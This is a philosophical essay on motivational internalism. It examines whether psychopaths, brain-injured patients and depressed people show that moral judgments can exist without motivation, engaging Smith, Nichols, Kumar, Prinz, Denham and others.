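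### Are psychopaths irrational?

The psychopath has to be irrational in some way we can recognise without looking at his moral motivation. If "irrational" just means "unmoved by what one thinks right", the practicality requirement is true but empty. Faraci and McPherson therefore state the condition in terms of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. For example, it is structurally irrational to believe both that the shop is open and that it is closed.

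Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths have serious deficits in practical reasoning. If these deficits explain why psychopaths are unmoved by their moral judgments, those judgments can be genuine without refuting Smith's version of internalism.

Psychopaths do a lot of damage to their own lives. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, quotes Cleckley on a patient called Chester, who hated confinement but kept behaving in the ways that repeatedly got him confined. Jasser also describes a card game in which the odds gradually get worse. Other players withdrew as they began to lose, while psychopaths played to the end and lost their winnings. Jeanette Kennett, whose 2002 paper Jasser draws on, thinks such behaviour shows a general indifference to reasons, since the psychopath cares little about anything beyond his immediate ends. Gary Watson goes further and argues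 that psychopaths can't value anything, because valuing a goal involves being ready to correct yourself when you fall short of it.

Finlay suggests that imprudence and callousness might go together because caring about someone else's pain, or about your own pain next year, may require vividly imagining a feeling you don't have now. A person who can't do this might ask both "Why should I care about them?" and "Why should I now care about my future self?", and both questions are hard to answer. Finlay doubts that psychopaths are as imprudent as they are callous, though, since one's own future feelings are presumably easier to imagine than other people's.

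Clinicians use imprudence to diagnose psychopathy, so the evidence that psychopaths are imprudent is partly circular. Five of the twenty items on the PCL-R are impulsiveness, irresponsibility, a parasitic way of life, proneness to boredom and the lack of realistic long-term goals. But a man could in principle score zero on all five and still be diagnosed, because the other fifteen items are worth up to 30 points, which is the usual cutoff. Such a man would be very unusual, but he would be cold, manipulative and careful, and an internalist who appeals to psychopaths' irrationality would have to show that he is irrational too.

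Imprudence and incoherence are also different faults. A man who doesn't care what happens to him next year, and sees no reason to care, is reckless, but his desires fit his beliefs. Chester is a better case for Smith because he hated the results of what he did. Even so, the irrationality must be what removes the moral motive. Suppose a man who gambles away his wages also steals a wallet, thinks the theft was wrong and feels nothing. His gambling may well be irrational, but it doesn't explain why his judgment about the theft doesn't move him. If any irrationality were enough, Smith could dismiss almost every amoralist as a counterexample, since almost everyone is irrational about something.

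If the thief thinks he ought to hide the wallet, and hides it, his general ability to be moved by thoughts about what he ought to do seems to be working. Many psychopaths must have this ability at least some of the time, since manipulating people takes some patience and planning. An internalist would then need to explain why it fails only when the judgment is moral.

### Feeling or reason?

Shaun Nichols has used psychopaths to argue against moral rationalism. He thinks they lack feeling, not reason. The moral/conventional task makes this somewhat plausible. Healthy children treat moral wrongs differently from breaches of convention when they are barely three, and a three-year-old does not reason better than an adult of normal intelligence. If psychopaths do worse than small children at this task, poor reasoning is unlikely to be the cause.

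The philosopher Chris Zarpentine develops this into an argument against Smith. On Smith's theory, acts can be right or wrong only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Zarpentine argues that psychopaths respond too weakly to other people's distress but have no defect of reason. Some of them could therefore be fully rational and still not want what the rest of us want. If so, reason doesn't require us to be moral, and Smith must either accept that there are no moral truths or give up his analysis of moral concepts. Zarpentine would give up the analysis, because he finds it at least as plausible that we have moral obligations as that the analysis is correct.

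Zarpentine relies partly on the claim that psychopaths think of moral rules as a kind of etiquette. This doesn't fit the strict answers of Blair's psychopaths, who seem to have treated etiquette as if it were morality.

Smith accuses the rational amoralist of intellectual arrogance for sticking to his own view of what is worth wanting when virtually everyone disagrees and he can't say why his opinion should count for more. Zarpentine answers that the psychopath may reasonably doubt that rational people would ever agree. People did come to agree about slavery and the rights of women, but Zarpentine cites Richard Rorty, who thought that sad and sentimental stories did more than reasoning to bring this about.

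Smith could do better by denying that feeling and reason are so separate. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he agrees with Bernard Williams that we can rationally criticise a person for lacking a desire she would have if she vividly imagined the thing in question. If Finlay is right about psychopaths' imagination, their deficit in feeling may also be a deficit in reason by this standard. But nobody knows whether a psychopath who vividly imagined his victim's fear would begin to care about it. There is a little evidence that he might, since some psychopathic offenders empathised when researchers encouraged them to. However, a torturer may imagine his victim's pain very well and enjoy it.

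Even if Zarpentine's argument succeeds completely, it threatens only those internalists who, like Smith, need the unmoved psychopath to be irrational. If Prinz is right that psychopaths make no moral judgments because they lack the relevant emotions, they may still be perfectly rational. That would challenge moral rationalism without challenging unconditional internalism. Rationalism could also be true and unconditional internalism false, if someone judged that she ought to do what reason requires but was too depressed to feel any inclination to do it.

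### What he ought to do, all things considered

Faraci and McPherson distinguish moral judgments from judgments about what one ought to do all things considered, which are supposed to settle what to do. A psychopath might think it morally wrong to empty his mother's account but also think that, all things considered, he ought to do it because he needs the money. He then acts on the second judgment. Faraci and McPherson point out that psychopaths seem indifferent to morality, not to judgments of this second kind, and that few real people might be indifferent to those. Psychopaths therefore seem to pose little threat to internalism about what one ought to do all things considered.

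Jasser recommends the same thesis for another reason. She argues that psychopaths and VM patients have trouble with norms of every kind, including those of prudence, etiquette and even consistency. One of her examples is a prisoner who told Robert Hare that he had never committed a violent offence, but had once had to kill someone. Jasser concludes that these people are not counterexamples to internalism, because they largely fail to recognise norms rather than recognising them and being unmoved.

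The prisoner may only have meant that the killing was justified and so, in his opinion, not an offence. Clinicians also identify psychopaths partly by their skill at deceiving people, and a liar has to keep his story consistent, so it is hard to believe that psychopaths can't recognize inconsistency.

Jasser's two conclusions are also independent. If psychopaths fail to recognise norms, they make no moral judgments, and traditional internalism needs no revision. If they do make moral judgments, the revised thesis may be true of them, but it no longer guarantees that a moral judgment motivates the person who makes it. The man who empties his mother's account could think it morally wrong and not care, as externalists claim. To restore the original claim, an internalist would have to add that whatever morality requires is also what one ought to do, all things considered. This is a form of moral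 rationalism, the view that Nichols and Zarpentine attack.

### Depression, weakness of will and normality

In *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, Milevski (2016) argues that internalists did not need to weaken their view. A person would be a counterexample only if they understood moral concepts, sincerely made a moral judgment and had no motivation to act on it. He argues that the clinical literature describes nobody who clearly meets all three conditions.

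Milevski's main case is weakness of will, which would refute internalism only if it left a drinker with no wish to stop. An externalist who just asserts that this happens is assuming externalism. As Milevski sees it, depressed people meet the first two conditions, but the evidence shows that they are lethargic, not that they have no moral motivation. He borrows Michael Cholbi's suggestion that a depressed person may be moved by her moral judgment but held back by the belief that nothing she does will make a difference.

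Milevski argues, in discussing psychopaths, that making a moral judgment knowingly but "uncaringly" is close to making it insincerely. This seems wrong. An insincere person says what she doesn't believe, and we sincerely say many things we don't care about, such as that it rained yesterday in a town we have never visited. Moral judgments may be different, but whether they are is what the dispute is about. Milevski is more convincing when he agrees with Eggers that we can't reliably show that a person completely lacks motivation.

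Depression and psychopathy are less alike than Milevski's treatment suggests. A depressed man's lack of motivation is general. As Faraci and McPherson observe, he also struggles to do what he thinks would make him feel better. His desires therefore don't fit his own view of things, and he seems irrational in the way Smith's version of internalism requires. Milevski doubts this, because depressed people are not usually deluded and may even see some situations more accurately than others do. But Milevski defines practical irrationality as failing to be guided by what one takes to be one's reasons, and a person with perfectly accurate beliefs can fail in that way. The psychopath's indifference is more selective, since he still wants money or excitement and goes after it.

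Depression also usually has a beginning and an end. A depressed mother may think it wrong to neglect her baby but feel no inclination to get up. When she recovers, she wants to look after him again and doesn't need to be re-persuaded that neglect is wrong. This suggests that she still held the judgment while she was ill, and that her illness kept it from motivating her. Faraci and McPherson compare this to a fragile vase in a well-padded box, which is still fragile although it won't break. A lifelong psychopath has no earlier period of ordinary moral motivation, and usually no later one, so we have much less reason to think that his condition is keeping a moral judgment from motivating him.

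This difference matters if the condition is normality, as Dreier proposed in 1990. "Normal" can't just mean "common". In a country where most people were psychopaths, an unmoved person would be normal in that sense and would refute the thesis. Faraci and McPherson instead take the idea to be that we can only imagine a moral judgment without motivation if the two usually go together. They describe a man who grows up without concepts like "ought" and then joins a society that has them. He learns to use "ought" in conversation but is never inclined to do what he says he ought to do. We are tempted to say that he uses the word only in inverted commas, but less tempted to say this of someone who was once moved by his moral judgments and then became depressed.

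A man who has been a psychopath since childhood is more like the newcomer than like the depressed mother. An internalist who accepts this explanation may therefore have to deny that most psychopaths make moral judgments, even though the normality version seemed to allow that they could. The explanation fits a VM patient like EVR better, because he was an ordinary moral agent for 35 years.

The normality version also risks being trivial. If a person counts as normal only when her moral judgments motivate her, the thesis is true by definition. An internalist could instead define "normal" as free of mental disorder, but clinicians recognise psychopathy partly by a lack of guilt and empathy, so this definition would make sympathy part of being normal. Externalists like Brink already agree that moral judgments motivate people with ordinary sympathy, and the connection would be necessary only because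 of how the internalist had defined "normal".

Some noncognitivists have a less trivial account. Björklund and colleagues describe the view that moral judgments are desire-like dispositions to act, which motivate a person only if her mind is working normally. On a related view, moral judgments have the function of producing action but can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. To apply either view to a psychopath, though, we need some evidence that he is in a state with that disposition or function. If the thought that theft is wrong has never moved him, an externalist can explain everything he says by attributing an ordinary belief to him.

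### An island of psychopaths

The last version of internalism holds that moral judgment requires only that people in a community are generally moved by their moral judgments. *The Challenge of Communal Internalism* (Tresan 2009) discusses a view of this kind. An isolated psychopath is no counterexample to it, because his neighbours are motivated. Faraci and McPherson distinguish two forms of the view. On the stronger form, the members of a community must generally be motivated by their judgments as long as they go on making them. On the weaker form, which Faraci and McPherson associate with Matthew Bedke, a community could lose its motivation and keep its moral concepts, but it could not have lacked that motivation from the start.

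Suppose a government moves two hundred psychopaths to an island. They all grew up among people who cared about right and wrong, and they all call theft wrong, but this doesn't motivate any of them. On the stronger form, they stop making moral judgments once they count as a separate community. A man who thought theft was wrong before the move, and still thinks so afterward, would then no longer be making a moral judgment, even though his thinking hasn't changed.

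An idea of Tresan's makes this less absurd. Faraci and McPherson illustrate it with "Tuesday beliefs", which are beliefs held on a Tuesday. A Tuesday belief is necessarily held on a Tuesday, and at midnight it stops being one without changing in any other way. Perhaps "moral judgment" is a similar label, which we give to certain beliefs only when motivation accompanies them. But then we learn little from internalism about the beliefs themselves. Whatever we call his belief, the man on the beach still believes that theft is wrong and doesn't care. Tresan argues that the usual considerations in favour of internalism support only a version without the metaethical consequences that philosophers have drawn from it.

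The weaker form allows the islanders to go on making moral judgments, because they learned their concepts in a community whose members were motivated by their moral judgments. To test it, we need a society that has consisted of psychopaths from the beginning. Faraci and McPherson doubt that we can learn much from imagining a people who never cared about anything that morality concerns, since it is puzzling why such people would start to talk about morality. But psychopaths care about themselves, and each would want the others not to rob him. They might well invent a word for acts like robbery, argue about whether it covers new cases, and punish people for doing what it describes. Yet none would feel any reluctance to rob a neighbour when he was sure of getting away with it.

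Whether this word means "wrong" depends on how they use it. If a man applies it only when he is the victim, it means something like "bad for me". If he applies it only to what the group punishes, it describes a local rule. But if he also applies it to his own robberies and to a stranger's robbery that nobody will ever punish, and says that the others are mistaken when they disagree, it would be hard to find a better translation than "wrong".

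A defender of community internalism could say that the islanders are motivated, since they want to stop one another. Eggers, for example, widens the definition of internalism so that wanting to keep other people from doing wrong counts as moral motivation. But the islanders want to stop robbery out of self-interest, and would want to even if they had no opinion about whether it was wrong. If this kind of motive isn't enough, the islanders are a society that makes moral judgments but has never been motivated by them, and community internalism is false. If it is enough, community internalism requires only that people have some use for moral words. An externalist can accept that, just as we can accept that people who never lent each other anything would have no word for debt, and still think that someone can know he is in debt without wanting to repay it.

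## Can the evidence test internalism without assuming the answer?

Anyone who wants to use psychopaths as evidence about internalism must first decide whether psychopaths make moral judgments. An internalist will look partly at what a psychopath is motivated to do, and if he isn't motivated at all, she will conclude that he has made no moral judgment. An externalist will set his motives aside and may conclude that he has made one. They could agree about everything he says, feels and does, and each could still think he confirms her own theory.

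Smith illustrates the point with witches. Suppose an anthropologist claims that witches don't need magical powers, and offers as proof a woman whose whole village calls her a witch even though she can't cast spells. Anyone who thinks a witch is by definition a woman with magical powers will answer that the villagers are wrong about her. Observing the woman for longer wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as a witch.

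Nichols argues that psychopaths understand moral requirements well enough and are defective only in feeling, so understanding must be separate from motivation. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, replies that this argument is circular, because psychopaths' defects support externalism only if we have already described those defects as an externalist would.

Kauppinen (2007), in *Essays in Philosophical Moral Psychology*, argues more generally that someone has to say what counts as a moral judgment before psychologists can study it. He thinks philosophers do this by reflecting on particular cases, not by observing people. In his example, a philosopher says that to think lying is wrong is to accept a norm that prescribes guilt for lying. On her view, people who don't accept such a norm don't think lying is wrong, even if they say they do. Psychologists can then study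 why people think lying is wrong by looking for what leads them to accept the norm.

Even if everyone agreed on this definition, it might not settle whether amoralists are possible. A man could accept that liars, himself included, ought to feel guilty, and still feel no guilt when he lies. Whether he must have some motive to be honest depends on what it takes to accept a norm, which the definition doesn't specify.

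Kauppinen also allows that evidence can sometimes change our concepts. Suppose our concept of moral responsibility required a kind of self-control that psychologists say nobody has. We could conclude that nobody is responsible for anything, or we could revise the concept and go on praising and blaming people much as before. Scientists have made similar revisions. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but physicists kept the term after they split one, because by then they knew enough about atoms to do without the old definition. If moral judgments are more like atoms than like witches, we might discover that we were wrong about what they involve.

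### Moral judgment as a natural kind

In *Psychopathy and internalism*, Kumar thinks that both sides have been using a criterion of moral judgment that suits their own theory, and that we can find a neutral one if moral judgment is a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that exists whatever definition we give it, such as gold or measles. Doctors could recognise measles by its usual symptoms before they knew about the virus. Once they knew what caused the disease, they could also recognise it in patients who never got the rash. In the same way, we can start with clear cases of moral judgment in ordinary people, find out what causal role these judgments play in their thinking, and then ask whether anything in a psychopath's mind plays the same role.

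Kumar takes his criterion from research on the moral/conventional task. A person makes a moral judgment if they conceive of an act as seriously wrong, wrong in general, and wrong whatever any authority says. Since the criterion includes neither feeling nor motivation, we can apply it to someone without knowing whether their judgments move them.

Blair's psychopaths only partly distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, because they were strict about hitting but almost as strict about talking in class. Kumar says that an impaired capacity like theirs yields only "proto" moral judgments, so psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism. Similarly, a man with thinning hair who never burns in the sun doesn't refute the claim that all bald men do, because he isn't clearly bald.

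Psychopaths don't confirm internalism either, and Kumar's defence covers only those whose capacity for moral judgment is impaired. Four psychopaths in Blair's best-known study answered like healthy people, so by Kumar's criterion they seem to have made ordinary moral judgments. If even one of them had no motivation to act on his judgments, internalism would be false.

### Is the criterion neutral?

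Kumar's criterion doesn't seem designed to favour either side. He uses it to deny that psychopaths refute internalism, but he also argues that internalism explains the evidence badly.

An internalist can still ask why a criterion based on the causal role of moral judgment leaves out motivation, since one of the most obvious effects of moral judgment in ordinary people is to make them act. Kumar could add motivation to his list of features. But he thinks these features usually occur together and don't have to, so a moral judgment could lack motivation as a tiger can lack stripes. Internalists think motivation is more like the 79 protons in a gold atom, without which it wouldn't be gold. Tigers and gold are both natural kinds, so calling moral judgment a natural kind doesn't settle which of them it resembles. If Kumar assumes it resembles tigers, he has favoured externalism before considering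 any evidence from psychopaths.

"Serious" is also less neutral than it looks. When a prisoner gives hitting a child 9 out of 10 for seriousness, he may mean that it does a lot of harm or that it matters to him. An externalist will be satisfied if the prisoner means that it does harm, but an internalist may insist that it has to matter to him, and then we can't apply the criterion without asking what motivates him.

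The criterion also excludes some people who clearly make moral judgments. An islander might think that his people must never turn away a stranger, because their ancestors promised not to, but that other peoples may do as they like. If he hides a fugitive at the risk of his own life, it would be strange to deny that he thinks it wrong to hand the man over, even though his rule isn't general and depends on what his ancestors promised.

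Denham mentions more familiar difficulties. Driving on the left in England is a convention, but its point is to keep other drivers alive. Some academics are indignant when a committee doesn't follow its own procedures. She still thinks there are enough clear cases for experimenters to use. This seems right for comparing groups of people, but it is less reassuring if we want to know whether one particular man, possibly the only real amoralist in a prison, has made a moral judgment.

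So the criterion is a reasonable place to start, and much better than asking whether a person is moved. But internalists who reject it aren't simply ignoring the evidence.

### If the findings do not hold up

Kumar's verdict on psychopaths also depends on Blair's results, which have problems besides the small sample. Sackris notes that Blair identified his psychopaths from their files and left out four of the twenty items on the checklist. The psychopaths' adjusted average score was 31.6, so some may have been below the usual cutoff of 30. Denham worries that one official's description of a prisoner in such files may just repeat another's. She also worries that a man may be chosen for a study because his file describes him as unfeeling, and the study then finds him unfeeling. She reports a suggestion that prison could teach people to treat all rules alike, since the staff enforced the dress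 code and the lights-out curfew as strictly as the ban on assaulting staff. But the other inmates lived under the same rules and didn't answer the way the psychopaths did.

Sackris is right that the evidence for an impairment is weak, but he overstates the case when he says that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. He counts Dolan and Fullam's study of boys in custody among the failures, but it found that boys with high psychopathy scores drew the distinction less sharply than the middle group once the teacher had lifted the rule. He also cites Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti, who point out that people can do badly on one task in one setting without having a diminished capacity.

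Suppose better studies show that psychopaths pass the task as easily as anyone else. By Kumar's criterion, they would then make full moral judgments, and he would lose his reason for denying that they are counterexamples. Externalists would still have to show that some psychopaths have no moral motivation. But an internalist who had welcomed Kumar's verdict could hardly reject his criterion just because the results had changed.

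A different result would cast doubt on the criterion itself. If healthy people often think that the wrongness of an act depends on time and place, as many did about the captain who whips a sailor, they don't fully meet the criterion either. We would then have to say that they too make only proto-moral judgments in these cases, or that Kumar has not described moral judgment correctly.

Sackris, who denies that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment, would reject the search for a criterion. He argues that for psychopaths to have an impaired capacity for moral judgment but otherwise reason normally, some part of the brain or some set of emotions would have to be devoted to moral judgment, and he thinks none is. He cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who compares the mind to a camera with automatic and manual settings. The automatic settings are our quick intuitive reactions, the manual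 mode is a slower, general ability to reason, and we use both on moral questions as we do on others.

This doesn't directly answer Kumar, who identifies moral judgment by what it does rather than where in the brain it happens, so different brain systems could produce it. A general ability can also fail on one subject. A man with good eyesight and a good memory may be unable to tell a thrush from a starling because he has never paid attention to birds. Similarly, a psychopath who has never paid much attention to other people's suffering could be a poor judge of moral questions without having a damaged moral faculty.

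A 2014 paper by Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley gives Sackris better support. They say that a group of things forms a natural kind when a single feature unifies it and lets us make distinctive generalisations about it, and they argue that no such feature unifies moral judgments at any level. Kumar can answer that the members of a natural kind don't all need to share one feature, since biologists don't expect to find a single feature shared by all tigers.

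If Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley are right, however, internalism faces a problem that has nothing to do with psychopaths. Someone's horror at torture and her opinion that inheritance tax is unjust may be different kinds of mental state. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all these different states necessarily came with motivation. An internalist could reply that motivation is what moral judgments have in common, but would need evidence for this besides internalism itself.

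### Do people need feelings to judge, or only to learn?

Kumar denies that psychopaths are counterexamples to internalism, but he thinks internalism is bad at explaining what is wrong with them. He distinguishes two versions. Categorical internalism treats moral judgment as all or nothing, and holds that anyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation. This gives us no reason to expect a partial capacity for moral judgment. Degree internalism allows for one, because it says that the capacity weakens as moral motivation does. If psychopaths have less moral motivation than other people, they should also be worse at moral judgment, and Kumar thinks they are.

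But Nichols can explain the same thing without internalism. On his account, people need certain feelings to acquire moral concepts but not to use them. A child who doesn't mind when others cry may never learn why hitting is different from talking in class. An adult who has learned this could lose the feelings and keep the concepts. Roskies's model of the ventromedial cortex is similar.

To decide between degree internalism and Nichols's account, we need people who lost their moral motivation at different ages. The table shows what we should expect if all of them now have very little of it.

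| | Lifelong psychopath | Brain injury in infancy | Brain injury in adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree internalism | Impaired moral judgment | Impaired moral judgment | Impaired moral judgment |
| Nichols's account | Impaired moral judgment | Impaired moral judgment | Normal moral judgment |

Kumar thinks that adults with VM damage support Nichols, because they seem to lack moral motivation but still make normal moral judgments. This argument would be strong if the facts were clear. But Kumar's criterion for moral judgment comes from the moral/conventional task, and the best evidence that these patients judge normally is that EVR passed a different test, Kohlberg's interview. J.S. did take the moral/conventional task, and he was as strict about every rule as the psychopaths were, although his injury happened in adulthood. Degree internalism predicts this result. One patient can't settle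 the question, but his result is a reason to keep it open.

We also need a way to measure how much moral motivation a patient has left. The patient's conduct is a poor guide, since *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) describes VM patients as continually making poor decisions in many parts of their lives. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, objects that skin conductance is probably not a measure of motivation either. This is plausible, since a nurse on her hundredth night shift may get up to help a patient without any change in her skin conductance.

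Yang also argues that experiments can't directly refute internalism because, although they can help us understand the bodily basis of moral judgment, a theory of norms has ideal aims that go beyond this. It is hard to see how this argument protects internalism, which is a claim about everyone who makes a moral judgment, including tired and selfish people. The argument would also deprive internalists of any support from experiments, and some of them think they have a good deal of it.

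### Prinz's empirical internalism

Prinz says that whether our ordinary moral concepts have an emotional component is an empirical question about what goes on in our heads. Kauppinen quotes this as a clear example of the approach he rejects.

Prinz argued in 2007 and again in 2015 that moral judgments consist of emotions, or of attitudes built from them, such as a readiness to feel guilty about stealing and angry at thieves. He concluded that moral judgments motivate people because emotions do.

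Kauppinen reports that Prinz cites brain-imaging studies in which areas associated with emotion were active while people made moral judgments or listened to morally loaded stories. These studies show that emotion often accompanies moral judgment, but not that emotion is part of the judgment. Similarly, a hungry man's mouth may water whenever he reads a menu, but he could understand the menu just as well when he isn't hungry.

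Prinz also cites evidence that emotions influence which subjects people moralise about. Here too, the emotion could cause the judgment without being part of it. Fear of flying may lead someone to believe that aeroplanes are dangerous, but the fear isn't part of the belief, and she might still hold the belief after a sedative calms her. Sackris describes theories on which people consult their feelings when making many everyday judgments, including what to eat and wear. If these theories are right, we would expect to find emotion in moral judgment even if emotion had no special connection with morality.

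Prinz can use psychopaths as evidence only if he has a reason, other than their lack of the relevant emotions, to deny that they make moral judgments. Blair's results offered one, but this part of Prinz's case, like Kumar's verdict, is weaker if those results don't hold up. Sackris also mentions a patient whose conception of morality had not changed even though his or her limbic system, a group of brain structures long associated with emotion, had been completely destroyed. One patient can't refute Prinz, particularly since other parts of the brain are also involved in emotion.

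If Prinz could show that moral judgments consist of emotions, he would have a good reply to the objection that experiments can only reveal how people happen to be. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and on the usual philosophical view nothing else could have been water. Kauppinen accepts that philosophers might discover necessary truths in this way. But Prinz would need to show that moral judgments consist of emotions, not just that emotions usually cause or accompany them.

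Cholbi uses evidence more modestly. As Roskies explains, he thinks internalism is the best explanation of why moral beliefs usually come with motivation. This doesn't beg the question, because externalists agree that they usually do. But externalists can explain this by sympathy, or by the desire to do what is right, and those explanations also lead us to expect that people without sympathy will often be unmoved. An internalist has to add that such people are not making moral judgments, which is the claim originally in dispute.

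### Denham and Murdoch

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that we can't see what morality requires unless we pay loving attention to other people, and that once we see it, we are drawn to it. In her best-known example, a woman thinks her son's wife is undignified and common, but after making an effort to look at her fairly, comes to see her as vivacious and unaffected. Murdoch regarded this as a discovery about the younger woman, not just a change in the older woman's feelings. So Murdoch was an internalist who thought that moral judgments are beliefs.

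Denham argues that psychopaths support this view. She compares moral judgment to seeing what a picture shows. Someone who couldn't see a bowl of fruit in a painting might still work out that it was there by using an enormous rule book that matched arrangements of lines and colours with familiar objects. A man who can't hear that a chord is harmonious could learn a rule about which notes go together. Both might answer correctly without perceiving the fruit or the harmony. Similarly, a child may know to call an act naughty because it makes the baby cry, before the crying means much to him.

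She calls a moral judgment "basic" if it comes from responding directly to other people's needs and feelings, and she thinks psychopaths mostly apply rules instead. She quotes Dan, who had a successful career in the media and struck people as lively and entertaining. When he was at school, his best friend died of leukaemia. Everyone else at the funeral was crying, and he noticed that he felt nothing. That night he decided he wouldn't miss his parents either, and went to sleep.

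Nichols would say that Dan understands other people perfectly well but doesn't care about them. Blair found that psychopaths pass standard tests of whether they can work out what others believe or intend. Autistic children often fail such tests, but they can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and their bodies react almost normally to pictures of people in distress. Nichols concludes that moral response depends on an emotional system largely separate from our ability to understand other minds.

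Denham has a good reply. The tests that psychopaths pass are about "cool" states such as beliefs and intentions, and psychopaths do worse with the states that matter most to morality. Those who score high on emotional detachment are poor at saying when someone would feel guilt, shame or remorse, and many have difficulty recognising sad faces and voices. The autistic children understand a good deal about what other people want and whether they are happy or sad, but regularly fail to understand that someone can have a false belief. So the studies don't separate understanding from feeling as neatly as Nichols needs.

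She concludes that the psychopath is a "distress egocentrist". He may know that his victim is suffering, but he doesn't represent the suffering as the victim experiences it, as something to escape from, and so it doesn't move him. She counts this as a failure of understanding as well as feeling.

But someone who can't fully understand suffering may still judge that causing it is wrong. A man who has never had a migraine doesn't know what one is like, but he can still think it wrong to give people migraines. Denham can answer that his judgment isn't basic, because it doesn't come from the right kind of response. But then we can learn little about moral judgments in general from the link between basic judgments and motivation, since she defines basic judgments partly by their origin in responses that already motivate.

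She therefore adds that nobody fully understands morality who can't make basic judgments at all. This claim gives us a reason to doubt that Dan understands why cruelty is wrong. But it is weaker than internalism, because it requires a competent person to be moved by some of her moral judgments, not all of them. Denham accepts that even morally mature adults sometimes just apply the rules, and that people who are exhausted or overwhelmed may be indifferent to right and wrong. At such times, she says, falling back on the rule book can help. If a woman too tired to care consults it and correctly concludes that she ought to ring her mother, an internalist still has to explain why she hasn't made a moral judgment, or find some motive in her to ring.
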